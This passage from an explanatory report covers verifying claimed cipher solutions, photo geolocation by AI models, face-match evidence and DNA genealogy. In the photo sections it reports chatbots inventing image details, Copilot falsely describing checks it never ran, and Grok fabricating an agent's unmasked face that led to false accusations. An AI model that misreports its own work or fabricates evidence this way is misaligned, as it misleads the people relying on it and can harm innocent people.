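Ed Giorgio, Patrick Henry and Rich Wisniewski, former cryptographers at the US National Security Agency (NSA), analysed and endorsed Baber's solution. Giorgio had been the agency's chief codemaker and its chief codebreaker. They accept that many names fit the symbols, but argue that there is other evidence for Marvin Merrill that a random name would lack. He was already a suspect in a murder. The grid and the reordering of columns resemble methods in a textbook by Helen Gaines that the killer could have read. The column order also appears to come from a keyword, "Elizabeth", the first name of the Black Dahlia.

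A keyword gives a column order when its letters are sorted alphabetically. The grid has only seven columns, so the analysts dropped the first E and the Z from ELIZABETH, leaving LIABETH. Numbering these letters from 1 to 7 and sorting them alphabetically gives A3, B4, E5, H7, I2, L1, T6, and the numbers match Baber's order.

A particular seven-letter keyword has about a 1 in 5,040 chance of matching by luck, but a nine-letter word can lose two letters in 36 ways, so the chance that some version of "Elizabeth" matches is about 1 in 140. The analysts would presumably have been just as impressed by "Dahlia", by the suspect's own names or by the name of one of the Zodiac's victims. With twenty candidate words as long as "Elizabeth", the chance of at least one match would be about 13%. Oranchak found that "one girl" and "on a desk" give the same order without dropping any letters, and that "Robinson"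 gives it without its second O. Allowing two dropped letters produced thousands more keywords.

The analysts also looked for a keyword that would generate the table of replacements, and settled on the first names of Cheri Jo Bates, a possible Zodiac victim. These reproduce six of the eight replacements, but three of the six depend on guesses about which letters the killer's invented signs represent. For example, the analysts read a circled 8 as a B, partly because a similar mark appears on bayonets like one that Baber says Margolis owned. Oranchak counted at least 2,880 ways to combine such guesses with different ways of writing the keyword. The analysts tried two of them in their report. Other words, including "forest", "buried" and "Barbara", also generate most of the table.

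A Swedish man, Thomas Hefner, then fitted the name to the 18 unexplained characters at the end of the 408-character cipher by removing the Es and misspelling Marvin. Giorgio called this further confirmation. According to Oranchak, millions of names would fit those characters, and Hefner did not test whether the patterns he noticed also appear with other names.

Giorgio's best reply is that people should judge these coincidences together. A critic can find another name, or another keyword, but would struggle to find a name that belongs to an earlier murder suspect and has a keyword that points to the victim. This argument is reasonable, and it could be decisive if the analysts had said beforehand what would count as a link. But their report states that it uses assumptions suggested by the solution itself. Oranchak compares this to drawing a target around an arrow that has already landed.

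The strongest part of the package is probably that police had already suspected Margolis of another famous murder. Few of the 80,000 names can belong to people with that history. The value of this match depends on whether the search found him without help. Oranchak reports that Baber was interested in Margolis as early as 2019 and was collecting newspaper articles about him in 2021. If that interest influenced the filters, the AI search did not discover the connection independently.

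Other codebreakers Oranchak consulted were mostly unconvinced. George Lasry, who led the team that read the lost letters of Mary, Queen of Scots, thinks no solution to such a short text has any value. Klaus Schmeh, who writes about unsolved ciphers, could not distinguish Baber's solution from coincidence. Satoshi Tomokiyo was more sympathetic and agreed that the analysts had found a chain of very strong coincidences, but wondered how many other names would have such a chain. Baber told Oranchak that the security expert Bruce Schneier had confirmed the solution, but Schneier told Oranchak that he had pointed out the same flaws to Baber.

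Two retired Los Angeles homicide detectives consider both cases solved, largely because of other circumstantial evidence. In this report's terms, the cipher solution is a lead, and Baber himself calls it an investigative tool rather than evidence. A test based on length can't show that he is wrong, since Shapiro treats most claims that fail it as uncertain rather than false. Baber has also read the killer's fourth cipher, Z32, as directions to a place connected with Short. In *Review of Baber's Z32 proposed solution*, coder1987 quotes a Daily Mail passage reporting that experts who had endorsed the Z13 solution could not confirm his Z32 solution.

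The FBI quickly confirmed the Z340 solution but has not endorsed this one. The radio station WFMD reported in April 2026 that a spokesperson had declined to comment on it, and no later police statement on the claim has appeared.

### Sixty-four numbers and a book

Claude Fable 5.1's solution of the Cyphral Distich is an example of a claim that left the solver very little freedom. Sir Thomas Urquhart, a Scottish royalist, published the cipher in 1653 at the end of the book *Logopandecteision*. It consists of two lines of 32 numbers and follows 32 petitions, which Urquhart called Proquiritations.

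The model's rule derives a number from each petition's place in the sequence. The first number is 5, and the fifth word of the first petition begins with O. The second is 3, and the third word of the second petition begins with G. Continuing through all 32 petitions gives "O God uphold King Charls the Second and". The second line starts again at the first petition and gives "make him the supreme ruler of this land".

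Láng ranks book ciphers low, partly because a solver who can choose any book, edition and way of counting has an enormous number of keys. In this case, the book is the one that contains the cipher. Jaff mentions one irregularity, which is that the solver has to count the Latin phrase "hinc inde" as a single word.

Sixty-four letters of English have about 226 bits of redundancy. If the model had tried a billion different rules before finding this one, that would add 30 bits to the key. If it could also have moved each of the 64 counts by a word in either direction, that would add another 101. Even with both additions, the chance of a false solution would be less than one in 10^28. The rhyme and the royalist sentiment make the reading more satisfying, but they are hardly needed as evidence.

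Jaff told the model to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers. Choosing a suitable problem can make an AI system's answers much more reliable.

The model then applied the idea to the Cyphral Octastich, a series of 285 numbers in Urquhart's book *The Jewel* (1652). Here each number is how many words to count on a page: page 1 for the first number, page 2 for the second, and so on. The result is an eight-line royalist poem with a short closing prayer. The fit is less exact than the Distich's, with 231 of 275 readable positions matching exactly and 44 off by one to three words. The model attributed these differences to hyphens, numbered paragraphs and other quirks of the transcription it used.

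A sceptic can count these exceptions as free choices. Choosing which 44 positions to adjust, and moving each by up to three words in either direction, would add about 280 bits to the key. The 275 letters have about 970 bits of redundancy, so the solution would still easily pass the test.

From position 159 onwards, every number refers to the page before the expected one, as if Urquhart had used one page twice. The solver needs only a few more bits to describe this shift, although it looks like a convenient excuse. The shift also explains how 285 numbers fit a book with 284 numbered pages, since the last number would otherwise have no page to refer to.

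Nine letters in the fifth line, which the rule gives as CONERTHTO, remain unread. The model tried assuming a shifted page, a dropped letter or a misprinted number, but none of these produced English. A reader has since suggested that "Conerth" is a family name, but leaving the gap is safer. The gap counts slightly in the solution's favour, because a method loose enough to get English from any numbers would have got it here too.

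A frequency count published long before the solution also fits it. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited Thomas Urquharts encrypted poems* (2019) lists 1 as the most common number in the Octastich, followed by 3, 2, 4 and 6. Urquhart would have produced this pattern if he usually took the first suitable word on each page, as the solution implies. This is only modest support, because Schmeh had explained the same pattern differently, with small numbers standing for letters and large ones for words.

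### Checking the printed books

The first serious objection came from a reader of Schneier on Security, who quoted a Wikipedia passage saying that the British Library's copy of the 1653 book contains no Distich. The model had worked from an 1834 edition. If an editor had added the cipher later, the rule would still be right, but the prayer would not be Urquhart's.

The objection turned out to be true only of that copy. In the Slovak article *AI zrejme rozlúštila 373 rokov starú šifru, otvorila však nový bibliografický problém*, kjfriedo confirms that the British Library's copy lacks the Distich but reports that a copy in the National Library of Scotland has it in full. kjfriedo also reproduced all 64 letters using the 1834 edition. Nobody has yet worked out which form of the book was printed first.

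The same person checked the Octastich and described the results in September 2026 in the comments below Schneier's post (2026). Scans of a 1652 copy of *The Jewel* in Glasgow gave the same unreadable letters, CONERTHTO, at positions 149 to 157. The Glasgow copy's pages are numbered continuously, so a missing or duplicated page can't explain the shift at position 159. The letters after the shift still matched the solution, although the first of them depends on how one counts a word that runs over a line break. At that point kjfriedo had not finished checking the 285 positions against the physical book.

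Oranchak, who had criticized Baber's claim in detail, checked both of the model's solutions and announced on 7 November that they appeared to be correct. He could trace the Distich only to the 1834 edition and the Octastich only to one from 1983, and he asked for help with the originals. His doubts about the books do not affect the arithmetic, and kjfriedo's library searches resolve at least some of them.

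### Trying the method on something false

Shannon's formula can't be applied to many claims, but a checker can still multiply together the number of options the solver had at each free choice, as with Belanger's claimed solution of K4. A French dialogue on love from the late sixteenth century appeared under a false name. It opens with a fourteen-line poem in which the first letters of the lines spell THOMAS SEBILLET. Shapiro supposes that the book has five such poems and that either the first or the last letters of the lines could spell a hidden name. That makes ten places to look, so finding a plausible author in one of them by chance is very unlikely. If the solver could instead pick any of the first ten letters in each line, there would be 10^14 combinations, and finding a name among them would prove nothing.

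When nobody can list all the choices, the best test is to run the same method on material where any answer must be false. The "Bible code" is the classic example. In the 1990s, journalist Michael Drosnin looked for names in the Hebrew Bible by reading letters at equal intervals, sometimes more than a thousand letters apart, and then searched the surrounding text for related words. He claimed to have used this method to predict the assassination of Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin. He said he would take his critics seriously if they could find assassinations in *Moby Dick*.

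Láng describes how the mathematician Brendan McKay and colleagues found hidden names in Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick*, including Indira Gandhi, Leon Trotsky, Abraham Lincoln, Martin Luther King and John F. Kennedy, with details of their deaths nearby. Princess Diana's name crossed those of her companion Dodi al-Fayed and their driver. Melville could not have known about the twentieth-century deaths, so the method itself must have produced the matches. McKay's group did not need to calculate how many choices Drosnin had made, because their search included the same kinds of choices.

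This kind of test helps only if people accept the result. In 2009 the literary scholar R. H. Winnick argued that Shakespeare had hidden the name of the Earl of Southampton, Wriothesley, in the *Sonnets*. In three of more than 2,100 lines, every letter needed for the name appears twice. Winnick checked sonnets by other poets and found such lines about as often. According to Shapiro, he kept the theory anyway and argued that the three lines had special poetic significance.

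Tomokiyo has suggested a similar test for Z13, using Baber's method to look for Ed Giorgio's name or another relevant one. A fuller version would take a hundred men who were small children in 1969 and whose names fit the grid. The same analysts would then use the same AI software to look for keywords and links to old murders for each name, without knowing which name Baber had proposed. If they found something as good as "Elizabeth" for ten of the hundred, the keyword would have a likelihood ratio of at most ten, far too low to single out one name among 80,000. If they found nothing comparable for anyone but Marvin Merrill, the critics would have to take the package much more seriously.

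For the Distich, a checker can shift every number by one petition, or apply the rule to a different book of the period, and see whether the result is still English. These trials take minutes, but for Z13 they would have taken a human team months. Oranchak complains that testing ideas is tedious and that too many people skip it. An AI system can do most of this testing overnight, provided nobody tells it which targets are false.

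## Checking photographs, places and faces

A photograph usually shows a place that still exists, so if an AI system names the street in a photograph, a checker can compare the picture with satellite and street images of that street. Faces are harder to check, because many people look alike and software can only measure how similar two pictures are.

The methods come from open-source investigation, which uses publicly available material such as posts, videos and maps. The best-known standard is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote for people who investigate war crimes and human rights violations. It is older than the AI tools that many investigators now use. In a *Call for Feedback*, the Human Rights Center and the organisation InterJust are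 asking investigators where the protocol falls short and what guidance they need most when they use AI.

### Preserving the picture and tracing it

An investigator who finds a relevant post should save it at once, because the platform or the user may delete it. Platforms are especially likely to remove graphic footage, which can be the best evidence of a crime. For use in court, the minimum under the Berkeley Protocol is the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. The investigator should also save the image file, any surrounding comments and the metadata (information stored with the file, such as when and where the picture was taken).

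The investigator then computes a hash of the file, as Paradigm did with the text of K4. If the hash still matches years later, nobody has changed the file since the investigator saved it, although somebody may have faked the picture before that. The original stays untouched in storage, and a log records everyone who has handled it. People work on copies, including when they ask an AI system for its opinion.

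The next step is to check the picture's provenance, or documented history. A reverse image search looks for other copies online. Investigators should call the oldest one the "first copy found online", because someone may have deleted an earlier copy or sent it only through private messages. An old copy can immediately refute a caption, since a picture that was online last year can't show yesterday's air raid. Failing to find an older copy is much weaker evidence that the caption is right.

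The investigator also checks whether other posts by the person who posted the picture suggest that he or she was in the country at the time, and whether that person belongs to, or takes money from, a group with a stake in the conflict. Fifty accounts that copied the same post still count as one source, like the three reports of a white van in the Hale file.

Metadata could settle where and when a photograph was taken, but platforms often strip it from uploaded images. The investigator then has to work from what the picture shows.

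### Turning a guess into a list of features

Radu Casapu is the reigning world champion of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where Google took its Street View images. An article by Georgia Tech, where Casapu is a student, describes how he decided where a picture of a country road was taken. A white house with a red, hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which fits northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he chose Galicia.

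Only the signposts helped him choose between the two countries, because the roof and the trees were about equally likely in both. The signposts can't identify the road, though, since many roads in Galicia must have the same kind. To find the exact spot, a checker needs an arrangement of features that exists in only one place.

In one test, the investigative group Bellingcat gave AI models a photograph of a hotel on the shore at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel just beyond the dunes. According to the group's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, most of the older models identified the country but not the town. Many of them noticed the wheel and answered Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel.

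"A Dutch beach with a Ferris wheel" sounds like a good reason to choose Scheveningen. A checker would replace it with a list that anyone can compare with maps and images:

| Feature in the photograph | Where to compare it | What would count against a resort |
|---|---|---|
| The Ferris wheel stands among dunes | Satellite images from the same season | Its wheel stands somewhere else |
| The hotel faces the beach | Street images and visitors' photographs | No hotel there has the same floors, balconies and roofline |
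| The wheel appears on a particular side of the hotel | A map | The wheel would be on the other side, or behind the hotel |
| Sand and dunes fill the foreground | Satellite and street images | A sea wall or promenade runs along that stretch |

The first row is enough to reject Scheveningen, where the wheel stands on a pier. Google's AI Mode was the first model to name Noordwijk, but its answer needs the same check. A satellite image of Noordwijk without the wheel would be only weak evidence against the town, because operators can take down a Ferris wheel at the end of the season. A hotel with the wrong number of floors would be much stronger evidence.

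The checker can then work out where the photographer stood. Suppose one corner of the hotel exactly covers one leg of the wheel in the picture. On a map, the camera must lie on the straight line through that corner and that leg. A second pair of objects that line up gives a second line, and the two lines cross at the camera. The line from a third pair should pass through the same point, and it almost certainly won't if the town is wrong.

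Before looking at the map, a person has to check that the photograph contains each feature the AI mentions, because AI systems sometimes invent features. Researchers at Georgia Tech asked Casapu and other top players to write down the reasons for their guesses, then compared these with the reasons AI models gave. The best model was 90% accurate and the players 96%, but the models' explanations were often vague and included details not in the images. James Hays, one of the researchers, noticed that the invented details usually agreed with the guess. Hays believes the models first identify a place, for reasons missing from their explanations, and then find evidence to support it. If so, a model's guess may be a good lead even when its explanation is worthless.

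### Fixing the time

The length of a shadow gives the height of the sun above the horizon:

tan(sun's elevation) = height of the object / length of its shadow

If a two-metre post in the Noordwijk photograph had cast a two-metre shadow, the sun would have been 45° above the horizon. At Noordwijk's latitude, about 52° north, the midday sun climbs to about 61° in late June but only 14° in late December. It reaches 45° only between early April and early September, so a caption dating the picture to Christmas would be false.

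The direction of the shadow narrows this down further. If it pointed due north, the sun was at its highest point of the day, at about 1.40 p.m. Dutch summer time. That leaves two possible dates, around 8 April and 4 September, because the midday sun passes 45° once before midsummer and once after. An error of one degree in the elevation would move each date by two or three days. The same error would matter far more in late June, because the midday sun stays within one degree of its highest elevation of the year for about five weeks.

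The checker has to know where the photograph was taken before trying this, because the calculation uses the latitude. Perspective also distorts shadows in a photograph, so the checker needs a map or a known object to work out their real length and direction.

The checker then needs other evidence to choose between April and September and to identify the year. Bare trees would point to April. If dated satellite images show a building without a roof in March and with one in June, a photograph of the roofless building probably comes from before June. Unusual weather helps most, because a flooded street might fit only one day, while clear skies would fit many days in both months.

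### Looking for manipulation

A picture can pass all these tests and still be false, because a forger can add a person or a weapon to a genuine photograph of a street. Checkers look for shadows that fall in different directions, reflections that do not match the scene, and repeated patches. A forensic examiner can also look for traces of editing in the file.

AI chatbots have been unreliable at verifying photographs. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven of them on ten genuine news photographs (CJR, *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, 2025). Every model called at least one photograph AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so for six. Sometimes a model gave opposite verdicts on a downloaded photograph and a screenshot of it. GPT-5 dismissed a picture of destruction in Gaza because it had not found it in any reputable outlet, although Reuters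 had taken the picture.

Chatbots also make the opposite mistake, calling fake photographs genuine. AFP (2025) found that Google's Gemini had generated a supposed photograph of a protest, and that Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both called it genuine. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact later reported similar errors in its own tests. Google objected that the charity had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said the current Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. Newer models may well be better, but a checker still can't rely on a chatbot's verdict without other evidence.

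The best protection against a forgery is a second record of the same event by someone else, not a cropped or mirrored copy of the first. If two strangers filmed an explosion from different streets, a forger would have had to match the smoke, shadows and passing cars in both videos.

### How well AI systems place photographs

In June 2025 Bellingcat tested 20 language models on 25 of its own holiday photographs and compared them with Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens, and the others did worse. Bellingcat repeated the test with 24 models two months later. To avoid leakage, it dropped five photographs it had since published. It scored the answers from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for a specific and correct place. This scale rewards guessing, since a model that gives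 no answer gets the lowest score.

Google's AI Mode did best in August. GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model that had done best in June. GPT-5 placed the Noordwijk beach in France, and in another test named the wrong country for a city street that the older model had identified exactly. Most of the models invented something at least once.

Models have improved a lot since then. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos", based on a comparison with GeoGuessr players. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, reported Bellingcat's own test of the claim on 52 photographs never published online. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 kilometres of the right spot, and several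 placed at least ten within one kilometre. Under some conditions they narrowed down the location faster than a person could, but none came close to finding the exact spot every time.

The game's scoring hides this weakness. Researchers at Stanford University worked out that GeoGuessr gives a guess about

5,000 × e^(−d / 1,493)

points, where d is the distance from the right place in kilometres. A guess that is 500 metres off gets 4,998 points, and one that is five kilometres off gets 4,983. The difference hardly matters in the game, but it would matter a great deal to someone choosing a military target or accusing the owner of a house. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, on which an improvement from five kilometres to 500 metres counts as much as one from 500 kilometres to 50.

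A smaller test in November 2026 shows why averages can mislead a checker. Fact-checkers at The Paper, a Chinese news outlet, took ten photographs from colleagues' phones, removed the coordinates and gave the pictures to six AI tools. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (澎湃新闻, 2026) reports that the free version of ChatGPT had a median error of 390 metres, compared with 151 kilometres for the top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players. But ChatGPT was more than 25 kilometres off on three of the ten pictures. Two other tools, GeoSeer and Doubao, were less precise on most pictures but scored more points overall because they made fewer large errors. The ranking could easily change, since each tool had only one attempt at each of ten photographs.

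The fact-checkers had also rated how hard each picture would be for a person. The easiest was a street scene beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, with a legible bus stop sign, but Gemini placed it in Japan. All six tools came within a kilometre on only one picture, which was taken in Spain and rated moderately hard. A checker therefore can't skip the pictures that look easy to a person.

AI systems that can move around a scene have weaknesses too. *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) tested 23 of them in Street View scenes, and the best did worse than a human expert. Many failed because they declined to answer or used up their allowed steps without choosing a place. All 23 had trouble finding and counting objects, which a checker must do to compare floors and balconies.

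Finding a photograph's origin is a different task from placing it on a map. In a test reported by CJR, the Tow Center asked seven chatbots for the location, date and photographer of each of ten news pictures. A person could have found these details fairly quickly with a reverse image search. Only 14 of 280 queries produced a fully correct answer. GPT-5 did best, but it was right only slightly more than a quarter of the time.

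Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and then searched for those words. This can work. Given a photograph of the October 2024 floods in Valencia, Perplexity identified a Spanish number plate, southern European buildings and muddy brown water, then found the date and the photographer. Grok also identified the plate and the buildings, but it placed the flood in Venice, Italy, based on a man's shirt marked "Venice Beach". OpenAI's o4-mini-high mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for one damaged by shelling in Ukraine, since the phrase "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both.

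An AI system can also give a false account of how it checked a picture. Asked about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot claimed to have read the file's metadata, run three reverse image searches, modelled the position of the sun and consulted US copyright records. It concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The uploaded file contained no such metadata. 澎湃新闻 reports that in the Chinese test, ChatGPT said afterwards that it had not really matched the terrain in Google Earth. A saved log of the tools a system used is better evidence than its own description.

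### What a face match is worth

Face recognition software turns each face into a long list of numbers. Its developers train it to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person, and the similarity score measures how close two lists are. The developers also choose the scale for the score, so one program might give two pictures a score of 99% and another might give the same pictures 80%. A score of 99% therefore does not mean a 99% chance that the pictures show the same person.

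To interpret a score, a checker needs the false-match rate, which is how often photographs of two different people score at least that high. Suppose the rate is 1 in 100,000, and police compare a picture of a robber with ten million driving licence photographs. They should expect about 100 false matches. If the robber is in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about 101 candidates. If he isn't in the database, all the candidates are innocent, and the closest match may still look very convincing.

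The same score would be much stronger evidence if the police had compared the picture with only one man, whom they already suspected because he had sold the stolen goods. An innocent suspect would have had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching. This assumes he looks no more like the robber than anyone else does. The rate is an average over many pairs of people, and brothers, or men of the same age and build in blurred pictures, would match more often.

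The Berkeley Protocol warns investigators to be especially careful when identifying a person by human features. The work usually requires a trained forensic expert, and an untrained person's comparison can be inaccurate or prejudicial.

Under many police rules, a face match is only a lead, because officers can't tell from the score which candidate is the right one. They need other evidence that doesn't depend on the same resemblance. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches after software had matched his driving licence photograph with a still from a shop's security video. A security contractor had also picked him out of a set of photographs, but she had seen only the video, not the thief. The software had chosen Williams because he looked like the man in the video, so a person comparing the same pictures was likely to choose him too. Under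 a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone on the basis of a face match alone, or of a photo line-up that directly follows one.

### Jakobus Onnen

The same question arises in the best-known historical identification made with face recognition. A photograph from the Second World War shows a uniformed German pointing a pistol at the head of a Jewish man kneeling at the edge of a mass grave. Al Moss, a Holocaust survivor, received the picture in Munich in 1945 and gave it to a news agency in 1961, during the trial of Adolf Eichmann. The photograph became known as *The Last Jew in Vinnitsa*, after a city in Ukraine.

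The title was wrong. DW's *Holocaust photo* (2025) reports that the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum received the war diaries of Walter Materna, an Austrian soldier, which included a much sharper print of the photograph. A note on the back dated it 28 July 1941 and placed it at the citadel of Berdychiv, another Ukrainian town. In his diary entry for that day, Materna described the murder of hundreds of Jews at the same pit. The historian Jürgen Matthäus, who had headed the museum's research department, published the new date and place in late 2023. A comparison of old and modern images also pointed to Berdychiv.

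As usual, the correction to the caption came first, from an earlier and better copy. The diary and the landscape then supported it. The note and the diary count as one source because they come from the same soldier, but the landscape is independent of him.

Several readers then wrote to Matthäus saying they recognised the gunman. One, a retired teacher, wrote that the picture had troubled his family for decades because the man resembled his wife's uncle, Jakobus Onnen. Onnen was born in 1906, trained as a teacher and joined the SS in 1932. In June 1941 he joined Einsatzgruppe C, a mobile killing unit. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A Historian Has Finally Uncovered the Identity of the Nazi Gunman*, Matthäus had named this unit as responsible for the killing before the teacher wrote to him.

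The teacher sent family photographs, and volunteers from Bellingcat compared them with the gunman using a face recognition tool that police have also used. DW reports a similarity of about 99%, and Smithsonian magazine reports 99.9%. Matthäus said technical experts had told him the match was unusually high. Onnen died in battle in August 1943, and his sister destroyed his letters, which might have shown where he was on the day the gunman was photographed.

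The tip and the face match are not independent. The teacher's family noticed Onnen because he looked like the gunman, and the software measured the same resemblance. Even if the family was wrong, Onnen looked enough like the killer to trouble his own relatives, so he would score far higher than a stranger. The rate for strangers therefore overstates how strongly the match supports the identification.

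This rough calculation uses invented rates. Einsatzgruppe C had about 700 men. If the gunman was one of them, and one man in a hundred looked enough like him for a relative to notice, about seven other members would resemble him. If one in a hundred of these lookalikes would score as high as Onnen did, the expected number of false matches is 0.07, and the probability that Onnen is the gunman is about 93%. If one in five would score that high, the expected number is 1.4 and the probability falls to about 42%. The result depends almost entirely on how often lookalikes score that high, which can't be worked out from the reported score.

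Onnen's service in Einsatzgruppe C is the strongest independent evidence against him. Very few German men of his age belonged to it, and Matthäus had connected the unit with the photograph before anyone suggested that Onnen was the man in it. But this evidence may not be fully independent, because a family that knew an uncle had served in such a unit would have been quicker to see him in the picture.

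The volunteers could test the face match more fairly by comparing the gunman with photographs of the other men whom readers thought they recognised, and of as many members of the unit as possible. If Onnen scored far above all of them, the match would be much stronger evidence. Matthäus calls him "most likely" the gunman, which is reasonable. DW reports a match "with 99% certainty", which treats the score as a probability.

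### Faces that AI systems invent

The print in Materna's diaries was sharper than the copies people had before, so it contained real detail that the others had lost. AI tools can also make a picture look sharper, but the detail they add is only what is likely for pictures of that kind and doesn't come from the scene.

On 7 January 2026 an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. He wore a mask in witnesses' videos, but within hours pictures said to show his bare face were circulating online. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the name Steve Grove was circulating with them, and that nobody could establish where it had come from. Users of X had apparently asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" the agent. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that Grok had made the faces from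 screenshots of a video in which he was masked, and that no recording showed him without the mask.

The screenshots contained no information about the agent's nose, mouth or chin. Grok could only make up features that fit his eyes and forehead, and a great many faces would have fit. Several versions of the picture circulated. An expert warned NPR that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details".

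Angry people soon found two men with that name. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, writes that one owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. He woke to find his Facebook page under attack, and pointed out that he did not live in Minnesota, did not work for ICE and had 20 inches of hair. The other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. The NPR journalist Brumfiel (2026) reports that the *Star Tribune*, NPR and others identified the agent as a different man, Jonathan Ross.

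Neither the invented face nor the unexplained name had any connection with the man in the video, though they seemed to support each other. Running the face through recognition software would have made things worse. The software could have found someone who closely matched the chin Grok had drawn, and the high match score would have looked like evidence.

Less than three weeks later, Customs and Border Protection agents shot Alex Pretti in the same city, and people shared an AI-sharpened still from a genuine video of the shooting. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) reports that the AI tool had removed one agent's head and hands and blended a leg into a gun on the ground. Anyone who looked closely could see these errors. The unmasked faces had no such obvious fault, so people could detect the invention only by going back to the original video and seeing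 that the agent was wearing a mask.

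## Checking a named suspect against DNA and other physical evidence

The face match against Jakobus Onnen was hard to interpret because nobody knew how many other men would have scored as high. With DNA, laboratories can calculate how often a stranger would match. If the police have a good sample from the person who committed a crime, they can compare it with a suspect's DNA, whether the suspect's name came from an anonymous letter, a retired detective or an AI system.

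Investigative genetic genealogy is a useful model for checking a suspect named by an AI, because it also produces names through a long chain of reasoning that can go wrong. Detectives start with an offender's DNA and look for relatives who have put their DNA in a genealogy database. Genealogists build family trees from those relatives until they reach a candidate. A laboratory then compares the candidate's DNA directly with the offender's.

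### How detectives found the Golden State Killer

The Golden State Killer murdered at least 13 people in California in the 1970s and 1980s and raped dozens more. He left DNA at many of the scenes, but the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that it matched nobody in the FBI's national database or in California's.

Police databases hold STR profiles, which record how many times a short sequence of DNA repeats at certain places in the genome. The number of repeats varies from person to person. A standard American profile covers 20 of these places. It is very good at telling people apart, but it can reveal only close relatives, such as brothers or sons. Genealogy tests read single letters of DNA, called SNPs, at more than 600,000 places, according to *Interpretation of DNA data within the context of UK forensic science*. That is enough detail for software to find long stretches that two people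 inherited from the same ancestor. Second cousins share about 3% of their DNA on average, and third cousins less than 1%.

The investigators needed another sample of the killer's DNA to make an SNP profile, but most counties had run out or wanted to keep the little they had. According to *Tracking Down Invisible Killers* (Berghaus, 2026), the team spent six months asking before it found a duplicate rape kit from 1980. The pathologist Peter Speth had collected it after the murder of Charlene Smith and her husband in Ventura, and it had sat unopened in a freezer for 37 years. The company FamilyTreeDNA agreed to make an SNP profile from it.

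Searches of two genealogy websites returned thousands of people who shared some DNA with the killer, but the closest were third and fourth cousins. A search of a third site, MyHeritage, found a second cousin. Second cousins share a pair of great-grandparents, so the team traced the family lines back to that couple and then forward through their descendants. They added a name to the family tree only after confirming it in records such as birth certificates and censuses. This left six men of about the right age who had lived near the crimes.

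Barbara Rae-Venter, the genealogist who had taught the team the method, also ran the killer's DNA through software that predicts appearance. The killer probably had blue eyes. Of the six men, only Joseph DeAngelo, a former police officer, had blue eyes.

The eye colour was weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose the killer was one of the six, each was equally likely, and such predictions are right nine times out of ten. The probability that DeAngelo was the killer would then be 0.9 / (0.9 + 5 × 0.1), or about 64%. Paul Holes, who led the hunt, told the Los Angeles Times that DeAngelo was not the front-runner at first.

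On 18 April 2018 detectives swabbed the door handle of DeAngelo's car while he was in a craft shop. The laboratory found DNA from three people. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the person who had contributed 47% of it had the same profile as the killer of the Smiths. The Los Angeles Times' *DNA lifted from Golden State Killer suspect at Hobby Lobby parking lot* (2018) reports that detectives wanted a more conclusive match, so on 23 April they searched the rubbish he had put out. DNA from a tissue also matched the killer's. They had watched the house for three days and seen no other man there. They arrested DeAngelo on 24 April, and he later pleaded guilty.

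An earlier search shows why detectives needed the swab and the tissue. KQED's *Earlier Search for California Serial Killer Led to Wrong Man* reports that in 2017 Holes entered a rare genetic marker from the killer's DNA into a database of 189,000 profiles. The results led to the family of a 73-year-old man in an Oregon nursing home, and a judge ordered him to give a DNA sample. He was not the killer, although he had the same rare marker.

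### What an AI system would replace

An AI system that named DeAngelo from the case file would have replaced the search for relatives, the family trees and the shortlist of six. The detectives would still have needed the 1980 rape kit and a sample from DeAngelo.

Genealogists start with the killer's DNA, so if they build the family tree correctly and completely, he is on it. An AI system that reads witness statements may miss him entirely. But if the AI system has not used the DNA, a match is independent support for its answer. A match in genetic genealogy is less independent because the search also uses the killer's DNA. It selects people related to the killer, who are more likely than strangers to have STR profiles similar to his.

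If the crime-scene sample came from someone other than the culprit, the genealogists will find the wrong man and the laboratory will confirm that his DNA matches.

### The rule against arresting on a lead

The Department of Justice (2019), announcing its interim policy on genetic genealogy, described a genealogical association as a lead that police then pursue by traditional means. The policy forbids them to arrest anyone based on that association alone. A laboratory must first compare the suspect's STR profile directly with the profile from the crime scene.

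The policy mainly covers unsolved murders and sexual crimes, and the unidentified remains of suspected murder victims. Police must search the national DNA database and pursue other reasonable leads before turning to genealogy. They must identify themselves to the genealogy service and use only services that tell customers about police searches. The Golden State Killer team would have broken these rules, because it used a pseudonym on one website. A later newspaper investigation, excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, found that the team also covertly searched two companies' private databases.

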